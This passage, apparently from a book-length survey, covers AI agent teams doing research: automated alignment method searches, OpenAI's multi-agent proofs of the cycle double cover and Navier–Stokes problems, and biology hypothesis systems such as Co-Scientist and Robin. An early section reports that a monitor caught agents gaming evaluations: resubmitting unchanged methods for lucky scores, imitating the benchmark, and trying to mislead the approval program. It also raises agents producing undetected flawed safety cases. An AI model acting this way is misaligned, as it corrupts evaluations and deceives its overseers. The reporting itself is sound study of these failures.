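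The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the test as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods cheaply, not as a direct comparison. The models cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid the researchers.

In another test, with 30 runs each, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. The agents apparently did not need a person's first idea, although people had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules. Chen and colleagues did not compare the team with a single agent, but they did remove the forum so that the five agents could not see one another's results. The team then closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 23.3% with the forum. Each version was run only once,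 so this is weak evidence that sharing helps.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because the agent had used the same audit to choose among more than 50 solutions.

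### Where the loop breaks down

A search exploits anything that raises the score, including mistakes in the scoring program, and Bianchi and colleagues had to repair theirs repeatedly. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, which is too few to distinguish an overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰ from none, so a scoring program could accept an invalid arrangement of spheres. The researchers eventually raised the precision for the sphere problem to 80 digits. A proof assistant would avoid rounding errors, but it can only check problems that somebody has stated formally.

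Agents may also break the rules knowingly. Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, and it found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that approves methods (some cases involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

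Even without cheating, a method can overfit by improving on the examples used to score it but not on others. The risk grows as the search reuses those examples. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to new tests. Gao and colleagues' language-model results have a similar weakness, because both systems used the same validation data throughout the search. They tested their protein method more rigorously, developing it on one dataset, then freezing it and applying it to all 217 datasets in a public collection. The average rank correlation rose from 0.657 to 0.700, but the average squared error got slightly worse, from 0.605 to 0.611. The agents had optimised the order of the predictions, not their size, so the method is better for choosing which protein variants to test than for predicting exact values.

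Some goals have no score. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has a benchmark for a failure that has not yet appeared, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each trial slow and expensive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how agents doing research that depends on judgement could produce a convincing case that a new AI system is safe, with systematic errors that neither they nor the people supervising them notice. Once somebody recognises such an error, they can add a benchmark for it, but the loop offers no way to find the error. Agents that are free to choose their own questions may avoid research that is hard to score in favour of whatever is easy to measure.

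## Mathematical proofs from teams of 64 to 10,000 agents

An unfinished proof is hard to score because no program can reliably determine whether the missing part is a detail or a step as hard as the original problem. A team looking for a proof therefore has to judge for itself which attempts are worth continuing. OpenAI has announced that its agents settled two famous problems this way, one in July 2026 with up to 64 agents and one in September 2026 with about 10,000.

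### The cycle double cover conjecture

In graph theory, a graph is a set of points joined by edges. A cycle is a closed loop of edges that visits no point twice. A bridge is an edge whose removal would cut one part of the graph off from another. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a list of cycles in which each edge appears exactly twice. The conjecture excludes graphs with a bridge because no cycle can pass through one.

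The corners and edges of a cube form such a graph. Every edge borders two of the six faces, so the outlines of the faces are the required cycles. A similar method works for any bridgeless graph that one can draw on paper without crossing lines. Many graphs cannot be drawn this way, so they have no obvious faces.

The conjecture is at least 80 years old, according to *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026), which cites a 1987 letter by the mathematician Bill Tutte. Most press reports gave its age as 50 years. Mathematicians had already proved it for many special kinds of graph.

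### What the prompt had already decided

OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"* contains the full instructions given to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that works as a team of agents. Ultra coordinates four agents by default, according to Scientific American, but this prompt allowed up to 64 at once through OpenAI's multi-agent mode.

A root agent directs the search. Its instructions are to begin with very different approaches and not to tell most agents which one currently looks best, so that they don't all follow the same attractive but incomplete idea. (EurekAgent's designers hid parallel sessions from one another for the same reason.) The root agent keeps a register of approaches, grouped by their underlying mathematical idea, and moves agents away from crowded ones. If an approach comes to depend on an unproved step as hard as the conjecture,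 the root agent marks it as blocked and reopens it only when someone proposes a new way forward. Agents share ideas between approaches only after each is developed enough to show its strengths and gaps. Throughout the run, some agents only look for flaws in candidate proofs.

OpenAI's staff had therefore made several decisions before the run began. They chose the problem and told the agents to assume that a complete proof exists, which discouraged the search for a counterexample. They ruled out partial results and explanations of why the problem is hard. They listed seven kinds of error to check for, such as mistaking a loop that repeats an edge for a cycle. They also suggested eleven kinds of approach, including flows and algebra, and the eventual proof combines a flow with linear algebra. A specialist would have thought of both, so naming them was at most a small hint. The agents still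 had to choose among the approaches, decide when to abandon one, and find the proof.

The prompt told the team to spend at least eight hours on the problem before returning or giving up. The team had a proof in just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says most of the prompt is there to make the model put in the necessary effort. If he is right, much of it could help a single agent too. We can't tell from the prompt alone what the agents did or which of the rules mattered.

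### How the proof works

The argument takes about two pages. Two mathematicians soon published clearer versions: Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, and Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*. The argument uses strings of three binary digits, such as 011, and adds them digit by digit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0 and any string added to itself gives 000.

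1. Mathematicians already knew that it is enough to prove the conjecture for graphs in which exactly three edges meet at every point.
2. In the 1970s, François Jaeger and P. A. Kilpatrick independently showed that one can label every edge of a bridgeless graph with a string other than 000 so that the labels at each point add up to 000. The three edges at a point might have the labels 001, 010 and 011.
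3. The new proof replaces each label with a pair of strings that add up to it. At each point, any given string must appear in exactly two of the three pairs or in none. For the labels 001, 010 and 011, the pairs {000, 001}, {001, 011} and {000, 011} meet both conditions.
4. Suppose the whole graph has such pairs, and take all the edges whose pair contains 000. At every point, either two of these edges meet or none do, so together they form separate cycles. The other seven strings give cycles in the same way. Each edge has two strings, so it lies on exactly two cycles.

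Finding suitable pairs at one point is easy, but every edge has two ends, and the pair chosen at one end may not match the pair chosen at the other. There is some freedom to adjust them, because adding the same string t to everything at a point leaves the pairs there valid. For an edge e between points u and v, the two ends agree if

t_u + t_v + ε_e f(e) = d_e

Here f(e) is the edge's label, and d_e is a fixed string that depends on how far apart the two ends were before any adjustment. The digit ε_e is 0 or 1, because the ends may list the same pair in either order. The unknowns are the strings t and the digits ε.

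A system of linear equations in binary digits has a solution unless some combination of the equations adds up to 0 = 1. The proof shows that whenever the unknowns in a combination cancel, the right-hand sides add up to the total number of ends of the edges involved. Each edge has two ends, so this total is even, which is 0 in binary arithmetic. No combination therefore gives 0 = 1, and the adjustments exist.

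The proof gives at most eight sets of cycles, one for each string. Scientific American describes these as eight loops, but each set can contain many separate loops. Oum points out that a stronger conjecture, that five sets are always enough, remains open.

### Verdicts and missing citations

Mathematicians accepted the proof within weeks. Carmesin writes in *The cycle double cover theorem* that it is correct. Noga Alon of Princeton University told Scientific American that it was surprisingly short for a conjecture that had received so much attention. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester called it "a very nice proof" that someone could have found in the 1980s. He suspects that people tried the most natural labelling, saw it fail as they had expected, and gave up, while an AI keeps trying small variations.

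Bloom also complained about the citations. In his view, the core ideas go back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, and a reader of OpenAI's paper might think the AI had invented the strategy. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* has ten references, including a survey by Jaeger and both proofs of the labelling theorem, but not the 1983 paper. Bloom assumes the earlier work influenced the agents, because models usually start by reading the related literature. That is plausible, since the prompt let them search for background, but they might also have known the ideas from training or worked them out independently. The theorem is new to the literature and specialists care about it, but the proof's strategy seems to be mostly old.

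Lean has checked the argument too. OpenAI released its own Lean version, which a follow-up paper, *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (2026), cites. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes another version, 5,713 lines long, that a separate system of agents wrote. It has no gaps in the new argument but assumes some older theorems without proving them. The formal check is mainly a second safeguard, because the proof is only two pages long and people can read it. Oum wrote his version for advanced undergraduates. He also lists a 1980 conjecture, about graphs with three edges at each point, that now follows from the theorem.

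### The Navier–Stokes problem

Few people can read OpenAI's second proof so easily. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the velocity u and the pressure p of a fluid at every place and time:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇ · u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of the fluid as it moves. The right side contains the effects of pressure, friction within the fluid (with viscosity ν), and an outside force f. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Without the viscosity term, these become the Euler equations.

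Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. A solver can prove any one of four statements. In A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, and in C and D, a blowup can happen when a smooth force acts on the fluid.

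OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims C and D. In its solution, a fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit, although its total energy stays finite. Rearranging the first equation shows why this is difficult:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

This formula gives the force f that would produce almost any chosen flow, including one that blows up. But when the flow blows up, the terms on the right normally do too, and so does the force. The solver has to find a flow in which these terms grow without limit but cancel precisely enough to keep f smooth.

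Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had come close to this. They combined an infinite sequence of smooth layers into a flow with a singularity, but the combined force was not smooth enough for the prize. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's solution relies heavily on their work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story. The result is new and important, but it completes a strategy people had developed over several years.

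### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI used an unreleased model that it had begun training on 28 August. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could send messages only within their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof.

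| | Work on Navier–Stokes | Average per agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output tokens | 130 billion | 13 million |
| Messages sent | 2.7 million | 270 |
| Messages per hour | about 31,000 | about 3 |

The averages are rough. *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that the effort grew from about 100 agents to 10,000. Many agents must therefore have worked for less than 88 hours. The totals may also include groups that worked on the problem without solving it.

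The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so the typical agent spent most of its effort on its own reasoning and messaged the others about every 20 minutes. Thirteen million tokens would fill a 200,000-token context window 65 times, so an agent that ran for the whole period must have repeatedly dropped or condensed its earlier work. The figures don't show how many messages each agent read, or how many of the 2.7 million messages were useful.

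Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the project's problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million.

### What OpenAI's staff did

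The agents had some human direction. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers set the new model to work on all six open Millennium problems and a few others. They gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The groups with C and D therefore knew to look for a blowup, but the assignment did not tell them that this was the right choice.

The staff also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked on one of these for about 50 hours and proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the large problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave those agents the Euler proof. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

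Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, as the cycle double cover prompt had done. Later, staff used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them on to others. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so by its account the staff did not supply mathematical ideas themselves.

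In July, a root agent was prompted to redirect the other agents and share ideas between approaches. In September, staff did much of this work, coordinating the groups and using Codex to summarise the findings. The agents appear to have done the mathematics themselves, but they shared the planning with staff. It is unclear whether the largest group would have found the proof without the Euler solution or the insights from other groups.

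Scientific American describes how a researcher named Ragavan used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on an open encryption problem that he had once tried to solve himself. He checked its progress every two hours and redirected it when necessary. After several rounds, it produced a proof that he believed was sound. Ragavan used his own knowledge of the problem to steer a small team closely, while OpenAI's staff steered a huge one by moving agents and passing on their findings.

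### The rumour and the priority dispute

OpenAI says it began the project because it had heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour, which was wrong in its details, concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. The two had collaborated privately on related problems for about a year, using several companies' models, including OpenAI's Codex. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They published it just before midnight on 7 September, about half a day before OpenAI's announcement, and said the leak had forced them to hurry.

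Buckmaster said OpenAI's effort started only after information about the pair's work had reached the company. He had asked whether the model was trained on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and said he received no answer about training. He said he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company thinks it unlikely, but possible, that it had improved its models using anonymised data from the pair's sessions.

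OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to a result on the Euler equations with a force, and points out that its own Euler result has no force and that the proofs differ significantly. These differences make direct copying less likely, but they do not settle whether the pair's drafts influenced OpenAI's result through training. Only OpenAI has the records that could answer this.

The rumour matters for judging autonomy even if no drafts reached the model, because it gave the staff a reason to spend millions of dollars on problems that they did not expect to solve. The agents had no part in that decision. The Pioneer quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any".

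### How the proof stands

Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The 166-page paper is very hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, expected it to help the field only after serious rewriting. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement about the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI then set up an advisory group to help review and publish results, but gave the group no say over the pace of OpenAI's work.

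On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported a further problem: the Lean version does not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. But Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

Lean has verified only the proof in the code. Even if the formal statement is right and the theorem is true, the argument in the 166 pages that mathematicians would read could contain an error that Lean's check would not reveal.

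On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that their 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate they have not yet released. Nobody outside their team had reported checking the result by late November.

OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. To award it, the Clay Institute requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. As of December 2026, OpenAI's theorem was probably true and had a formal proof, but there was still no version of the paper that other mathematicians could readily follow.

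### The flood of results that followed

In early October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once from the same unreleased model, The Next Web reported that month. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. Three larger claims followed on 26 October. One is a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction. Another is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, a physics framework whose mathematical foundations are the subject of another Millennium problem.

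Alpöge then announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps over about six weeks. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge does not yet understand all of it.

| Claim | Verification by late November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors |
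| Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions | OpenAI has released the model's output for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI has released the model's output for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists consider it |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Outside Lean specialists have confirmed the code and the formal statement |
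| Navier–Stokes blowup without a force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | No reported outside check |

For the Riemann proof, the specialists made the checks that Lean leaves to people. They confirmed that the formal statement matches the original hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions, and they ran it through several independent checking programs. These checks are stronger evidence than a Lean file alone. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* also reports that specialists have certified the proof, but another article in the same newspaper said that no outsider had checked it.

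These announcements don't give a success rate. Bloom remarks that companies attack many open problems at once and report only the successes. The Navier–Stokes project is more informative than most because OpenAI named the six Millennium problems it had tried, of which its agents solved one. More than half of the agents' tokens, about 170 billion, went to other problems, and the only solution OpenAI reported from that work was the Euler result. But staff moved agents off the other five Millennium problems after a few days, so these were not full attempts.

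### Whether the problems needed a team

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to another famous conjecture, reportedly the answer to a single query. The problem, from Paul Erdős, is to place n points in a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n itself. The counterexample shows that for some fixed δ > 0, however small, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least

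n^(1+δ)

pairs at distance one. That is more than the conjecture allows.

This result has been checked unusually thoroughly. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a short, human-verified version of the proof and trace its crucial ideas to several earlier mathematicians. *Beyond the Library* describes a 14,831-line Lean version that relies on two older theorems, and its developers compared the statements of those theorems with the original papers. An independent version relies on the same two theorems, and plby's public repository *Erdos90* contains another Lean proof.

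Bloom regards the unit-distance and cycle double cover problems as similar, because both were much easier than expected and neither needed a large new theory. If one query was enough for the first, a single agent might have managed the second. Other results also suggest that some old problems don't need a team. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, solved an Erdős problem with one prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that in August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade, and put the total computing cost at about $2,000, or $200 per result, far less than for Navier–Stokes. But a single query or a low cost does not prove that only one agent worked on the problem, because a product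 can make several attempts in parallel before it answers.

A team saves time if the work can be divided well among its agents. The following figures are upper limits, calculated as if every agent worked for the whole run.

| Problem | Agents | Duration | Same hours of work for one agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cycle double cover | Up to 64 | Under 1 hour | Under 3 days |
| Euler equations without a force | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | About 7 months |
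| Navier–Stokes with a force | About 10,000 | 88 hours | About 100 years |

A single agent could have done in a long weekend as much work on the cycle double cover conjecture as the whole team did. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a single agent, so it is unclear whether the rules for keeping approaches separate helped.

At the same pace per agent, 100 agents would have needed about a year to do as much work as the Navier–Stokes team did, so using a single agent was not practical. This doesn't show that the proof required that much work, or that the agents' 2.7 million messages helped. The model was new and kept improving during the run, and the agents received the Euler solution and selected insights from other groups. Any of these could have mattered more than the number of agents, and OpenAI reports no run that would separate their effects.

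Alpöge and Buckmaster's work suggests that close direction by experts can replace some computing power. The two mathematicians obtained their Euler result before OpenAI's project began, using models that anyone could buy. They knew which line of research looked promising and pursued it for months, while OpenAI gave its agents every version of the problem and had them try many approaches at once. If their November paper is correct, they also reached a stronger Navier–Stokes result than the 10,000 agents did, but about eleven weeks later, after OpenAI had shown that a blowup with a force was possible.

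## Biology hypotheses that people test in the laboratory

Testing a drug means giving it to living cells, and later to animals and patients, whereas mathematicians can check a proof by reading it or running it through Lean. Agents can do much of the reading and reasoning before a drug experiment and some of the data analysis afterwards, but people still grow the cells and add the drug.

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that propose biology hypotheses, Co-Scientist from Google DeepMind and Robin from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Both teams stress that a scientist would always be involved, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both groups present only biological data and mostly simple hypotheses, in which a certain drug is predicted to help with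 a certain disease.

### Co-Scientist's tournament of ideas

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal. A supervisor agent breaks it into steps and coordinates six other agents, whose jobs Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes:

1. The generation agent proposes hypotheses from the literature and data.
2. The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the search covers different ideas.
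3. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
4. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate.
5. The evolution agent refines and combines the highest-ranked hypotheses.
6. The meta-review agent passes on lessons from the debates and writes the final proposal for the scientist.

The revised hypotheses go back into the tournament, and the cycle repeats. Most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses against papers and databases. But all the agents run on Google's Gemini model, so a factual error in the model could affect the proposal, the review and the ranking.

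The tournament uses Elo ratings, a method from chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, which is roughly its chance of winning, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustments.

Suppose A is new and has a rating of 1200, while B has won some matches and has a rating of 1300. Then E_A = 1/(1 + 10^0.25), or about 0.36. If A wins and K is 32, a common value in chess, A gains 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points and B loses the same number. The ratings are now 1220.5 and 1279.5. If B had won, as expected from the ratings, B would have gained only 11.5 points and A would have lost the same number.

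A high rating means that the AI judge often prefers a hypothesis to its rivals. The rating is not based on experimental results, so a wrong hypothesis can rank highest if the argument for it is persuasive.

### Leukaemia cells in a dish

*Eye on AI* (2026), from the American Association for Cancer Research, describes how Google's researchers had Co-Scientist look for existing drugs that could treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Repurposing drugs is attractive because much of the safety testing has already been done.

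Specialists reviewed the suggestions and chose five drugs for the first laboratory tests. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells at concentrations that doctors could plausibly use in patients. But doctors had already tried two of these, binimetinib and pacritinib, in people with this leukaemia, so they were hardly new suggestions.

The researchers also looked for candidates with no published evidence that they work against the disease. One of the three they reported, KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells at low concentrations. This result is stronger evidence of novelty, but KIRA6 is a research chemical that no regulator has approved for any use, so it lacks the main advantage of repurposing.

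The *Nature* paper also covers drug combinations. According to Nature Asia, the researchers caution that the proposed treatments would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing.

Many chemicals harm cancer cells in a dish, so three successes out of five do not by themselves show that Co-Scientist chose well. To show that, the researchers would have to run the same tests on drugs from another source, such as a list that specialists drew up without Co-Scientist.

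### Liver scarring and bacterial DNA

A small experiment compared AI and human suggestions for treating liver fibrosis, the scarring of the liver. Co-Scientist proposed targeting three groups of proteins that control which genes are active. Gary Peltz of Stanford University tested drugs against these proteins, and two drugs he had picked himself, on organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs for two of the three AI suggestions reduced scarring, and neither of his own choices did. With only five candidates, the difference could easily be luck.

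Steven O'Reilly of the British biotechnology company Alcyomics objected that the drugs were already well known to reduce scarring and that the result contained nothing new. Peltz's comparison doesn't resolve this objection, since drugs already known to reduce scarring are also more likely to pass the test. Using these drugs for the human liver may be new, but that is a narrower claim than discovering a new target.

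The other dispute concerns a hypothesis about how certain pieces of DNA reach many different species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working this out. The pieces build their own virus-like shells, and the team found that these shells pick up tails from various viruses that infect bacteria. The tail determines which species the DNA can enter. Before publishing this, the team put the question to Co-Scientist, whose top hypothesis matched the finding.

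The collaborators already had the answer from their own experiments, although Nature Asia credits Co-Scientist with having "uncovered key genetic mechanisms behind antimicrobial resistance". They had also given the system a 2023 paper in which they showed that the shells take tails from viruses. Penadés replied to critics that all the pieces had been published, but separately, and that the system put them together, which seems fair. The system still had to infer that different tails would explain the range of species, but that is a much smaller step than starting from nothing.

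### Robin and dry macular degeneration

Robin adds data analysis to the cycle. Two of its agents search the literature, Crow for short summaries and Falcon for long ones. The third, Finch, analyses laboratory data by writing and running code. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness with few treatments.

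The retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, normally swallows and digests the debris that light-sensing cells shed. It does this less well with age, especially in people with macular degeneration. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make these cells swallow more debris.

| Step | Robin's agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the disease | – | Chose dry macular degeneration |
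| Choose a laboratory test | Read 151 papers, ranked ten possible causes and proposed a test | Changed the material that the cells had to swallow |
| Choose drugs | Read about 400 papers and ranked 30 candidates; later proposed more | Tested the top five, then ten from the later list |
| Run the experiment | Wrote an outline | Worked out the detailed procedure, grew the cells and ran the tests |
| Analyse the data | Finch wrote and ran the code | Wrote Finch's instructions, prepared the genetic data and repeated the analyses |
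| Decide what to do next | Proposed a follow-up experiment and new drugs | Decided which proposals to pursue and when to stop |

Robin also ranks by comparing pairs. Thirty candidates form 435 pairs, from which the software draws 300 at random for an AI judge. It then gives each candidate i a strength s_i that best fits the results, assuming that i beats j with probability

s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Elo uses the same formula, with s = 10^(R/400). It updates the ratings after each match, while Robin fits all the results at once.

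Ghareeb and colleagues compared the judge with human experts. On average, 7.25 of its top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 expected by chance. Some agreement was likely because the judge's instructions were built from experts' own comparisons. The experts were also inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again, they made the same choice only 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The judge repeated its choice 88% of the time, but that doesn't show its choices were correct.

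Ghareeb and colleagues noticed that Robin almost always called its tools in the same order, so they rewrote it as a program that calls them in a fixed sequence, which makes it a pipeline in the sense used earlier.

### What the eye-cell tests found

One of the first five candidates, Y-27632, made the cells swallow more. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the drug switched on, and Finch found three times the usual activity in ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. ABCA1 may be a new target for treatment, but the experiment does not show that changing it would help an eye.

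The strongest candidate in the second round was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan use to treat glaucoma. Finch's analysis found that it increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase.

The person who repeated the analysis also subtracted a background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe that signal as minimal, so subtracting it probably does not explain the gap. Robin can run ten copies of Finch and combine their conclusions, but that would not correct a mistake they all make.

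The comparison between the two drugs is also uneven. Ghareeb and colleagues used the highest concentration they found in the literature for each drug, so the cells got ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at only 20. They acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

### Whether ripasudil was a new idea

Ghareeb and colleagues claim that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before, and that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for this disease because of their effect on phagocytosis, the process by which cells engulf material. Earlier publications had already proposed ROCK inhibitors for the disease and, separately, described their effect on phagocytosis.

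Scientists had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, a form of the disease in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. Ghareeb and colleagues traced Robin's choice of Y-27632 to one paper in its literature search, which had shown the effect on swallowing in cells from human donors. Their reference list also includes a 2021 paper whose title states that blocking the enzyme ROCK is enough to restore swallowing in certain defective retinal cells.

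Robin therefore linked a known effect to a disease where that effect might be useful, then picked a drug of the same type that doctors already use in the eye. Ghareeb and colleagues accept much of this and describe the system as combining insights already in the literature. They argue that such links often go unnoticed for years. For example, scientists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib works by 2010 but only discovered ten years later that it can protect hearing.

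The team's description of Robin has become somewhat more modest. The 2025 preprint calls Robin the first multi-agent system able to fully automate "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process". *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, calls it the first multi-agent system for biological discovery to join those steps in one continuous workflow.

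### The Virtual Lab's nanobodies

The Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford University described in *Nature* in 2025, designs new molecules instead of looking for uses for existing ones. An agent acting as principal investigator leads meetings with agents acting as an immunologist, a computational biologist, a machine-learning specialist and a critic. All of them use the same language model. A human researcher sets the goal and the meetings' agenda.

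The task was to design nanobodies, small fragments of antibodies, that attach to newer variants of the coronavirus. The agents decided to improve four known nanobodies. They planned a procedure that used three existing programs to suggest mutations, predict how the mutated nanobody would sit on the virus, and estimate how tightly it would hold.

The procedure produced 92 designs, 23 from each starting molecule, and people made them and tested how well they attached to the virus's spike protein. Two attached better to a recent variant while still attaching to the original virus. One in 46 is a reasonable yield if testing is cheap and one good molecule is enough. But the experiment did not compare the procedure with specialists using the same programs or with a single agent, so it does not show how much the meetings contributed.

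Novelty is easier to judge here than for a repurposed drug because the exact molecules were new, although the starting nanobodies and the design programs were not. How people describe the result is a bigger problem. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) write in *Kosmos* that the Virtual Lab designed nanobodies that "neutralize" the virus, but the tests measured attachment. A nanobody can attach to a virus without stopping it from infecting cells.

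### Kosmos and the accuracy of its statements

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, analyses data and searches the literature but runs no experiments. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it works for up to 12 hours. An average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, in which the agents read about 1,500 papers. The Virtual Biotech and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind also analyse biological data, and a later chapter covers them.

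The agents in Kosmos share findings through a "world model", a structured record that Kosmos updates with summaries of each finished task. Kosmos uses this record to choose the next round of up to ten tasks. At the end, it writes three or four reports that link every statement to a paper or to the code behind it.

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked experts to judge each one without seeing Kosmos's code or sources. The percentages they give match the following counts:

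| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines evidence | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

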